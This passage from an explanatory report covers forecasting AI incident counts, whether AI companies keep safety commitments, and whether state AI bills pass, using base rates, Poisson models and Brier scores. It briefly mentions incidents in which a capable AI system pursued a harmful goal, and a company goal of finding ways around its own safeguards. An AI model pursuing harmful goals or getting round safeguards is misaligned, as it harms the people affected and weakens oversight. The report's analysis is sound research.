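Because the left side is a logarithm, a straight line on the right means the count grows by a constant factor each year. The last term is zero until 2021 and then grows by c each year, so the growth factor is eᵇ before 2021 and eᵇ⁺ᶜ after it. The team added this break because the counts had started rising faster around then. It also gave recent years more weight. If the weight fell by 30% for each year back (an invented figure), the 2024 count would have about four times the weight of the 2020 count.

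To test the model, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 after fitting the model to data from before that year. It compared the results with a naive baseline, which took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Poisson model | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 95 or 101 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |
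| Average error | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

(The team did not give the baseline's forecast for 2022, but the average error implies that it was off by about three.)

The baseline was closer than the model in two of the three years. The model had a lower average error only because the baseline missed 2024 by 55, since a three-year average lags behind a count that is growing quickly. For 2024, the growth rule gives 149 × 149/98, or 227, which is off by 12. The model was off by 11, so its extra complexity reduced the error by only one incident in the year that accounts for its lead over the baseline. One year can't settle whether the model or the growth rule is better.

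The backtest was also slightly too favorable to the model. The team chose 2021 as the break after seeing the later counts, which a forecaster in 2022 could not have done. And it adjusted the fitted curve to prevent dips, so the model could not forecast a sustained fall in incidents.

To get ranges, the team ran many simulations with slightly different growth rates and random variation. A plain Poisson model would have made the ranges too narrow, because it assumes that incidents occur independently, which makes the variance of a count equal to its average. With an expected 120 incidents, the standard deviation would be √120, or about 11, and 90% of outcomes would fall between about 102 and 138. The actual count for 2023 was 149. Real counts vary more than the Poisson model allows because news coverage and editors' work tend to come in bursts.

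The team widened its 90% ranges until they contained all three of the test years. This is weak evidence that the ranges are right, because ranges with only a 70% chance of containing each outcome would contain all three about a third of the time.

For 2025 the model's median forecast was 302 incidents, and the *AI Index* reported 362. The two counts differ slightly (for 2024 the team had 215 incidents and the *AI Index* had 233), so it is fairer to compare growth. The model's forecast implied growth of 40%, while the *AI Index* figures show 55%. Applying the forecast growth to the *AI Index*'s 233 gives 327, 10% below the reported 362. The growth rule would have given 310 from the team's own counts, compared with the model's 302.

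### Forecasts for 2030

The hackathon team's main finding was that recorded incidents could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. It divided its 2030 range, about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, by 215, which it describes as the 2025 figure adjusted for the months still missing. But 215 is also its total for 2024, and its median for 2025 is 302. Dividing by 302 gives a rise of 4 to 8 times in five years. The median forecast for 2030, 1,902, is 6.3 times the 2025 median.

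The range for 2030 is probably too narrow as well. Its width is about two-thirds of the median, while the widths of the team's one-year ranges in the backtest averaged about 1.7 times the count, even though forecasting five years ahead should be harder than forecasting one. Small differences in growth also compound. Starting from the *AI Index*'s 362 incidents, growth of 40% a year gives about 1,900 in 2030, while growth at the latest rate of 55% gives about 3,300.

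Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, made projections from the OECD's data. They used exponential smoothing, which updates a running estimate every month and gives older months steadily less weight. Their data ran from January 2018, when the monitor was finding about 20 incidents and hazards a month, to October 2024. They offered three scenarios for 2030:

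- more than 2,500 a month if AI spreads unchecked
- around 1,000 a month with moderate growth
- fewer than in 2024 under strong regulation

The highest scenario is more than 30,000 incidents a year, at least 12 times the top of the hackathon team's range, but most of that difference comes from the choice of database. Nobody will be able to score the scenarios in 2030, because they have no probabilities attached and together allow for almost any outcome. Exponential smoothing can extend a curve upward or downward, but it doesn't model regulation, so the idea that regulation would cause the downward curve comes from the researchers.

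The scenarios are hard to check early because the OECD series is unclear. Cebrian and colleagues report a peak of 844 a month in early 2024, while the *AI Index* shows no month above 435 through January 2026. The *AI Index* left out hazards, which may explain the gap, though the OECD could also have changed how its software sorts stories. Someone who compared the two figures directly would conclude that incidents had halved.

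### Exposure, delay and media attention

A count can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. We can write them as a product:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use over which harm can occur. For driverless cars it could be miles driven. The following example uses invented figures.

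| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 4 million | 10 million |
| Collisions | 20 | 30 |
| Collisions per million miles | 5 | 3 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 6 |

The recorded count triples even though incidents per mile fall by 40%, because mileage grows 2.5-fold and the share of incidents recorded doubles. The share may have doubled because one notorious crash made reporters more interested in minor ones. If it had stayed at 10%, the count would have risen from two to three, and dividing by miles would have shown the improvement correctly. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare trends rather than estimate absolute levels, because a stable reporting bias cancels out.

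Few kinds of AI have a measure of use comparable to miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated exposure for deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or voices, from the "stars" that programmers gave eight deepfake tools on the website GitHub. Stars are a weak substitute for miles because a star is more like a bookmark than a use, and most people who make deepfakes never visit GitHub.

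The most recent counts are too low because some incidents are reported late. For driverless cars, reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, though a few very late ones raise that average. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that about half of the reports appear within 17 days, 59% appear within 30 days, and about 12% take more than a year. If the database held ten incidents from a month ago, a forecaster could estimate the eventual number as 10/0.59, or about 17. This correction, called nowcasting, works only if delays stay the same. It also doesn't account for the time editors take to add a published story to the database. Because of that lag, editors added 41 incidents from 2025 in the middle of 2026.

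Media attention is the hardest of these to measure. Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater scrutiny of AI, and that reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. The OECD has noted that incidents have recently fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Some of the growth in the count may therefore come from growth in AI journalism. The share could have fallen because stories about investment or new products grew faster, so the decline doesn't prove that AI is getting safer.

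None of this makes the growth rule worse at predicting the count. The rule works regardless of why the count is rising, as long as the causes continue together. But a forecaster who wants to assess danger has to separate those causes.

### The driverless-car comparison

Driverless cars are one of the few AI technologies for which a news-based count of incidents can be checked against a fuller record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the reported collisions with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state.

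The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, based on how health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A formula assigns the phase using how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

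Parts of the test made these poor results likely. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, and the formula puts every such month in the first phase. California had collisions every month, so those 46 months could never match, and they account for most of the 72 disagreements. The database's series also seems to have included crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas supervised by a human, which California's record of driverless tests would not cover.

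Small numbers also limit the correlation. As an invented example, suppose the state recorded an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and each collision had a 7% chance of entering the database, purely at random. The database would then be a fair sample of the collisions, but the correlation between the monthly counts would still be only about 0.38. Yearly totals would be less noisy. So 0.123 is low, though even an unbiased news record might not have produced a correlation near 1.

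Abraham and colleagues also used the California mileage data to calculate incidents per million miles, which fell by 0.023 a month from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of recorded incidents was flat over that period while miles driven grew, and they conclude that more driving, not worse driving, explains the counts. The decline in the rate is compatible with cars becoming safer but does not establish it, because the p-value is 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this strong would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

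### Do experts have to interpret the data?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that formulas applied to news reports are inadequate and that panels of experts should decide which phase a risk has reached. They offer little evidence for relying on panels, because they didn't convene one. Instead, they read the database entries themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, the expansion of the robotaxi company Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023.

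We can compare those dates with the five shifts a statistical method found in California's collision record. The 2016 date falls before the comparison period, and the other two come six months and two months after shifts in the state data. The same method found three shifts when applied to the AI Incident Database alone, two of them in the same months as shifts in the state data. By this measure, the human reading did no better than the statistical method. The researchers also knew the industry's history and had the state data, so the test was not blind.

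They used facts that the formula lacked, such as which cars had a human supervising and which companies were expanding, but a rule could use those facts too. For example, it could exclude the Tesla incidents, count only those in California and include the number of companies operating there. This resembles the earlier finding that experts are better at choosing what to measure than at combining the measurements.

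Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the driverless-car paper, give experts a smaller role. They rank direct measurement first, then estimates built from several partial sources, and ask experts for a plausible range only when neither is available. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, they say the analyst should not give an estimate.

A fair test would give experts the news reports without the state data, ask them to name a phase for each month, and score them against a formula that had the same information. Testing forecasts of yearly totals would be even easier, since experts would only need to write down a number. There appear to be no published expert forecasts of either database's yearly count to score against the rules in this section, and the growth rule itself has only a short record.

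### Frequent incidents and rare disasters

Each incident counts as one entry in the AI Incident Database, whatever its scale. The Hugging Face intrusion is one entry, and so is an AI-generated picture that won a photography contest in Inner Mongolia before the organizers took back the prize.

A single entry can also represent harm to thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold. Six of the 12 entries were about individuals, so nearly all of the estimate must come from a few broader entries, including a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase also reflects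 a change in what was made public, since similar conversations presumably took place in 2024 without anyone publishing a figure. Sidhu and colleagues list the lack of an agreed way to count harm that one model spreads across many people as an unsolved problem.

Most recorded incidents involve common, usually smaller harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies every entry in the database, attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. Its *AI Incident Tracker* shows that most recent incidents of deliberate misuse are fraud, scams or targeted attacks. Even in the category for failures of AI systems themselves, the overwhelming majority of incidents involve a system that wasn't capable or reliable enough. Incidents in which a capable system pursued a harmful goal are a tiny part of the total.

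Suppose the average rate of severe incidents rises tenfold, from one every five years to two a year. The expected yearly total of all recorded incidents would rise by only 1.8. If that total is about 562, even a simple Poisson model gives it a standard deviation of about 24, so we couldn't detect the change from the total. And if scams doubled, the total would jump even though the risk of a disaster had not changed.

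Using the count to forecast disasters requires assuming that severe incidents are a fixed share of all incidents. That might be reasonable for car crashes, where the same kind of error can cause minor damage or a death. It is much less plausible for AI incidents, because fake celebrity advertisements and AI agents breaking into computer networks would have to rise and fall together.

The spread of severity also matters. In simulations of how regulators might handle reports, Cebrian and colleagues assumed that damage follows a Pareto distribution, in which most events are small and a few are enormous. The worst fraction q of events then causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of all damage, where a lower α means more extreme events. The worst 1% of events cause 22% of the damage if α is 1.5, the value they assumed for risks that experts report, and 66% if α is 1.1. Small incidents are of little help in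 determining which value is right, because the values differ mainly in what they imply about extreme events, which have hardly ever happened.

A forecaster interested in severe incidents therefore needs a separate question with its own definition, such as "Will an AI system's failure kill at least ten people in one event by the end of 2027?" The yearly total won't supply a base rate for that question, but near misses of the same kind might, if the forecaster uses Laplace's rule or a more cautious version of it to turn them into a probability. But the most useful records may stay private. The EU and California now require some AI companies to report the most serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

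## Forecasting whether an AI company will do what it says

The best available base rate for how often AI companies keep their promises comes from the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on each one (the original 15, plus Apple, which signed in 2024). A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed it was doing what it had promised.

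The average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company had published something about what its models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only two had arrangements for sharing safety information with the government. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

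Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged about 45%. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, could explain the whole gap. Six of the seven July signers belong to it, and none of the September signers do. Inflection, the one July signer outside the Forum, scored 37%. Company size could also explain the whole gap, so early signers may not take their promises more seriously.

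These scores measure disclosure, an imperfect proxy for conduct, and can be too low or too high. Companies may have complied more than their scores suggest, because only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. Scores can be too high because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, which helped raise that commitment's average to 92%.

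The 52% also covers a narrower outcome than forecasters usually try to predict. It is roughly the chance that a company had published evidence of acting on part of a promise within a year and a half of making it. Anthropic has already started working with embedded evaluators, so the forecast for the end of 2027 is about whether that work will continue.

### Safety frameworks and pledges to pause

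A second set of promises has a clearer outcome. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and manage severe risks from their models. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of these 20 companies (60%) as having published a framework. IBM and Samsung have published something narrower, and the other six have published nothing.

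An older copy of METR's list, from when xAI's framework was still a draft, has the same six companies. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no full framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the February 2025 deadline. The no-change rule has worked well for companies that had already missed the deadline.

Publishing a framework is a fairly weak test of whether a company keeps its word. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies had fallen short on at least one part of the Seoul promise. Those that fell short included Meta and xAI, which are both among METR's 12.

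Companies have a worse record on promises that would require large sacrifices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. The same four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest scores on the White House commitments, so a good record on less demanding promises didn't carry over to the more demanding ones.

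Companies sometimes keep a commitment even when it is expensive, though. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The choice of examples may also reflect the views of the people who chose them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns.

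### A score for a single commitment

These records suggest four predictors for an improper linear model: the company's past compliance, how easy the promise is to keep, how easily outsiders can check it, and whether rivals are keeping similar promises. A forecaster can rate each from 1 to 5, where 3 is typical and higher ratings mean the company is more likely to keep its word. The forecaster then averages the four ratings, giving each equal weight.

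To turn the average into a probability, the forecaster can start from the base rate. A 52% chance means odds of 0.52/0.48, or 1.08. Each point above 3 then multiplies the odds by 2.2, and each point below 3 divides them by 2.2:

Odds of keeping the commitment = 1.08 × 2.2^(average rating − 3)

Probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The figure of 2.2 was chosen by hand. It gives 84% to a commitment rated highest on everything and 18% to one rated lowest on everything, which is close to the range of company scores in the White House study. The table applies the formula to two promises by an imaginary company with a good record.

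| | Publish a safety report with every major model | Stop training if a model reaches a danger level before safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Past compliance | 4 | 4 |
| Cheapness | 4 | 1 |
| Ease of outside checking | 5 | 2 |
| Rivals keep theirs | 4 | 1 |
| Average rating | 4.25 | 2 |
| Odds | 2.90 | 0.49 |
| Probability of keeping it | 74% | 33% |

For Anthropic's embedded evaluators, someone might give 4 for past compliance, 3 for ease of compliance, 4 for checking (the evaluators would notice if they lost access, and might be free to say so) and 3 for rivals. The average is 3.5, which gives a forecast of 62%. Changing any one rating by a point would move the forecast by about five percentage points.

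The White House study has too few independent cases to estimate the four weights from data. By Dawes's rule of thumb, four predictors need 60 to 80 cases. The study contains 480 scores, but they come from only 16 companies, and one company's habits affect all 30 of its scores. How cheap a promise is to keep and how easy it is to check depend mostly on the promise rather than the company, so for those predictors there are only eight commitments to learn from.

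A sample of sixteen companies is also too small to establish whether 2.2 is the right number. The data can't be used to test whether past compliance predicts future compliance, because the researchers scored each company only once. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence, so promises that are hard to check would score badly even if every company kept them. The study gives a usable average, with a standard error of about five points, but individual companies typically differ from that average by about 20 points.

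### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed safeguards the company should have in place before its models reached certain capability levels. Many people understood it as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, even if competitors carried on, though the policy allowed revisions if competitors weren't following similar commitments. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors didn't.

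Suppose someone had asked on December 31, 2025, whether Anthropic would drop that commitment during 2026. The no-change rule gives 0%. The commitment had lasted 27 months, so Laplace's rule gives 12/(27 + 12 + 1), or 30%. The White House average implies 48%, if we treat a dropped commitment as the same kind of failure as an undocumented one. The equal-weight score gives 67%, since the second promise in the table is much like this one. However, the score deserves no credit for this forecast because its ratings were chosen after the result was known.

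The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions between September 2023 and May 2025. At that rate, measured over the 27 months to the end of 2025, the chance of at least one more revision in 2026 was about 74%. It was harder to foresee that the revision would remove the commitment to pause.

No forecasting platform seems to have asked whether an AI company will do what it says. The closest question, on the play-money betting site Manifold, was whether Anthropic's RSP security commitments, as of October 28, 2023, would cause it to pause for at least a month. One commenter, writing before Anthropic had fully defined the relevant capability level, gave about a 5% chance to a stricter version, in which the company would pause until it had really solved the problems. The commenter rightly doubted that the policy would make Anthropic pause, but because the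 5% was for the stricter version, we can't score it against the statistical rules.

Some outsiders issued warnings without probabilities. A comment under the LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Mikhail Samin for arguing publicly in November 2025 that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The commenter contrasts him with someone who claimed afterwards to have made a private prediction, which nobody else could check.

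The available accounts of what Anthropic's staff expected were also given afterwards. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If he remembers correctly, those employees were less accurate than Laplace's rule. But some of the conversations may have happened before anyone was planning a change. The employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, and so knew more than they did.

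### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but nine months later it delayed a model on its own, moving the start of pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that no particular incident led to the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to work such as alignment. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

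Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but, as the Future of Life Institute noted, only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. A forecaster who relied on that condition, or on the dropped commitment, would have expected no delay. Forecasters need separate base rates for whether a company keeps its promises and whether it acts cautiously.

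This time a platform, Manifold, had recorded a probability. Its question *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* asked whether a company would do so for safety reasons before January 1, 2027. In May 2026 the probability was 25%, based on only three traders. Halting the training of a specific model counts, so Anthropic's delay seems to qualify.

If no earlier announcement qualified, Laplace's rule would have started from the 42 months without one since ChatGPT's release. It would give a probability of 7/(42 + 7 + 1), or 14%, for the last seven months of 2026. For a "yes" outcome, the Brier scores are 0.56 for Manifold, 0.74 for Laplace's rule and 1 for the no-change rule. All three put the probability of "yes" below 50%, but this is a poor test of the methods because, like the Hugging Face break-in, it is a single event chosen because it happened.

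The result also depends on what counts as a pause. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which covered the period before 2026, allowed a pause of any length, so a six-week delay would count as much as a two-year halt.

Manifold did better on two earlier questions about how Anthropic would classify its models. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* stood at 72% for an announcement by the end of the year. ASL-3 is a level of risk that calls for stronger protections, and Anthropic activated those protections in May. In January 2025, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, about the next level up, stood at 6%, and Anthropic made no such announcement that year. These two forecasts have a Brier score of 0.04, but adding the one about a pause raises it to 0.21, so three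 questions are far too few to judge the platform.

No staff forecast of the delay seems to be on record, but outsiders had a hint. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" one of its safety thresholds, for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. On November 10, a new filing confirmed that it had met the threshold. A forecaster could have read this 20 days before the announcement and raised the probability of a delay. The first filing was in effect an insider forecast that came true, though Anthropic decided when the threshold had been met.

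The delay also shows how hard it is to rate cost in advance. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, though most people would have rated a delay as expensive for a company competing to build the strongest model.

### What insiders know and what they say

Private plans provide information that no public indicator contains. The employee rewriting Anthropic's policy knew in 2025 that the company might drop its commitment to pause. People on the pre-training team presumably noticed in November 2026 that the new run had not started. Even Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals with target dates, omits passages that all full-time employees can read.

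Inside knowledge is most useful over short periods. A plan to start training in January is good evidence about January but much weaker evidence about December 2027, because a competitor, a court or a new manager could change the plan several times before then. Insiders also differ in what they know, and someone who works on a company's products may have no better idea of its safety plans than a careful outsider.

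Loyalty can make even honest insiders overconfident. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. They may find it hard to believe that the company would abandon that practice. Many insiders also have a financial interest in their company's success, and executives have to think about investors, customers and regulators whenever they speak. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

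Confidentiality also affects which insiders the public hears from. The institute reports that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. A company uses official statements to share what it wants people to know, and leaks come from employees with a strong enough reason to break the rules. A journalist who hears from three worried employees can't tell how many calmer or frightened ones kept quiet.

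Surveys would reach more people, but their results can be weak evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that an Anthropic risk report's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions.

An insider's forecast is therefore most useful when it is specific, covers the next few months and is recorded before the event. For example, "there is an 80% chance that we will start training in January" is much more useful than "we take our commitments seriously".

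### The nearest thing to a scored contest

No published contest seems to have scored insiders and a statistical rule on the same questions about company conduct. The closest substitute is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has completed, changed or retired. For four of the goals it set in February 2026, Anthropic said in advance how confident it was.

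| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two under way by April 2 |
| Find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished October 6, 2026 |
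| Check systematically that Claude's training and behavior fit its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Moderate, and high for some parts | Partly done, then retired October 19 |

The archive gives no probabilities, so we have to supply them. If "high" means 90% and "moderate" means 70%, and we count the first three goals as successes and the last as a failure, Anthropic's Brier score is 0.15. A rule that gave 52% every time would have scored 0.24. If we count the last goal as a success, Anthropic's score is 0.05 and the rule's is 0.23.

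Anthropic comes out ahead either way, but the comparison is unfair to the rule. The 52% comes from broad promises that the White House negotiated, while Anthropic picked these goals itself, partly because it thought it could achieve them. Anthropic also judged its own results and could move its deadlines. Ten days before one stage of a security project was due, the company postponed it by four and a half months. A better rule would use a base rate for dated goals that companies set themselves, but no other company seems to have published a comparable record.

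A proper contest would need outside judges and ratings fixed in advance. It could also ask insiders to forecast whether their rivals, as well as their own employer, will keep their promises. Accurate forecasts for both would suggest that the insiders understood the industry, whereas high probabilities for their own company alone would look more like loyalty.

Comparing the two methods would also require many questions. Suppose the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions. Reliably detecting an average difference of 0.05 would then take about (2 × 0.25/0.05)², or 100, questions. At the pace of Anthropic's roadmap, one company would take many years to supply that many.

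### Would companies game the score?

Companies pay attention to published ratings. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. Some companies may respond by improving their safety, while others may just learn to appear safer.

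The easiest way to game a score based on disclosure is to disclose more. Suppose a company satisfies 11 of the White House indicators, or 37%, and already follows five other practices without disclosing them. It could raise its score to 53% by publishing five documents, without changing what it does. A forecast of its next score might still be accurate, but the score would no longer reflect its conduct in the same way.

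A company can also improve its record by making promises that are easier to keep. One of Anthropic's current goals, due on January 15, 2027, is to publish either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Allowing for a change of mind may be sensible, but the company can keep this promise without producing the proposal. If a forecaster gave it the same weight as a promise to stop training, Anthropic's record would look better than it should.

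The Future of Life Institute lets its experts decide how much weight each indicator deserves, which makes its grades harder to game but brings back the inconsistency that a fixed rule avoids. A forecaster who wants to keep the rule could instead measure past compliance only on promises that required a similar sacrifice, and give credit only when someone outside the company has confirmed the result. Because so few promises on record required much sacrifice, the past-compliance rating would often have to stay at 3.

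## Forecasting whether an AI bill will become law

Forecasters have far more past cases for legislation than for company promises. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) covers 68,863 bills in the US Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 became law. Someone who knows only that a member of Congress has introduced a bill should therefore put its chances at about 3.6%.

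State legislatures pass far more AI laws than Congress does. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists 1,208 AI bills for 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Of these, 144 (12%) became law, compared with 99 of 634 (16%) in 2024. The share fell because the number of bills nearly doubled while the number of new laws rose by almost half.

*AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites National Conference of State Legislatures figures of 1,539 bills and 280 laws by late November 2026, or 18%. The two organizations count differently, so this doesn't show that AI bills have become more likely to pass. New York University's Center on Technology Policy has kept its own count in both years. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the center found 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The 2025 total eventually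 reached 159. If the 2026 count grows in the same proportion after July 1, it will reach 109 × 159/121, or about 143.

### What counts as an AI bill

Several groups counted the AI bills of 2025. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, give figures from a Vanderbilt University database that covers almost anything about AI and a much narrower list kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers bills that could affect private companies' AI.

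| Count | What it includes | Bills | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, to August | Any AI bill active in 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| MultiState, full year | AI broadly, including driverless cars and study groups | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| IAPP, to July | General rules for private organizations | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, to autumn | Bills likely to create duties for AI companies | 210 | 20 | 10% |

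The two broad counts cover a similar number of bills but give very different rates, so "AI bill" figures from different trackers may not be comparable. A bill that would impose safety duties on AI companies most closely resembles those on the two narrower lists, which suggests a base rate of about 10%. This rate is slightly uncertain because the Future of Privacy Forum counted bills that had passed both chambers but that a governor could still veto.

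Unfinished sessions can distort the rate much more. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), sorted 386 bills from 2025 by theme and checked their status on October 20. Of the bills on transparency and trust, 15.5% had passed and 80% were still active, so about 4.5% had failed. The passage rate is 15.5% if active bills count as failures and 78% (15.5/20) if they are left out. The first figure is probably much closer to the final rate, because most bills die by sitting in committee until the session ends, without being voted down.

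Bills can also carry over from one year to the next. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, 23 of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026 allow this. In a hypothetical session, legislators introduce 100 bills, pass ten in the first year and pass eight of the remaining 90 in the second. The passage rate is 10% for the first year and 18% for the whole session. A tracker that lists the 90 remaining bills again in the second year would show 18 laws from 190 entries, or 9.5%. A forecaster needs to check whether a rate covers one year or a whole session before using it, and whether the forecasting question has the same deadline.

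### States and topics

A bill's chance of becoming law depends heavily on the state. Van Erven (2026), in *2026 State Session Recap Report*, calculated what share of bills on any subject had become law by August 17, 2026.

| State | Bills | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 6,939 | 78 | 1.1% |
| New Jersey | 9,742 | 280 | 2.9% |
| Illinois | 5,930 | 494 | 8.3% |
| New York | 16,078 | 1,428 | 8.9% |
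| Texas | 7,274 | 1,206 | 16.6% |
| California | 2,247 | 777 | 34.6% |
| Colorado | 626 | 436 | 69.7% |

Some of these figures cover one year and others a two-year session, and New Jersey and California were still passing bills in August. Arkansas's rate was even higher than Colorado's, at 96.7%, but only because its 2026 session dealt almost entirely with budget bills that had to pass.

The spread between states also explains why estimates of the national rate disagree. MultiState says that less than 15% of state bills become law, while Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, say more than 30% do. Adding up van Erven's figures for the 50 states and Washington, DC gives 19,832 laws from 122,588 bills, or 16%. Averaging the 51 percentages gives 28%. Adding up the bills gives most weight to states like New York, where legislators introduce thousands of bills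 that never become law, while averaging the percentages gives Colorado's 626 bills as much weight as New York's 16,078.

AI bills pass slightly less often than bills overall, of which 16% pass, but the difference may have nothing to do with AI. New York and Illinois, which both have low passage rates, were among the five states with the most AI bills in 2025. The passage rate in a bill's own state is a better starting point for a forecast than the national rate for AI bills.

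A bill's topic seems to matter less than its state. Van Erven found passage rates between 20% for trade and 36% for agriculture, with most topics in the 20s. The differences may be larger among AI bills. Denford and colleagues found that 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance had passed, or 38.6%, more than double the rate for transparency bills. They suspect that governance bills meet little opposition because the bills mostly set up institutions and provide oversight of the government's own work.

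Classifications of AI bills by topic are fairly unreliable, though. In earlier work, the Brookings team found that none of the bills it tracked on nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material had become law. MultiState counts 67 laws on deepfakes in 2025, almost half its total, and deepfake laws address much of the same material. Different dates and definitions might explain the conflict, but a forecaster using a topic's base rate should check which bills were counted under that topic.

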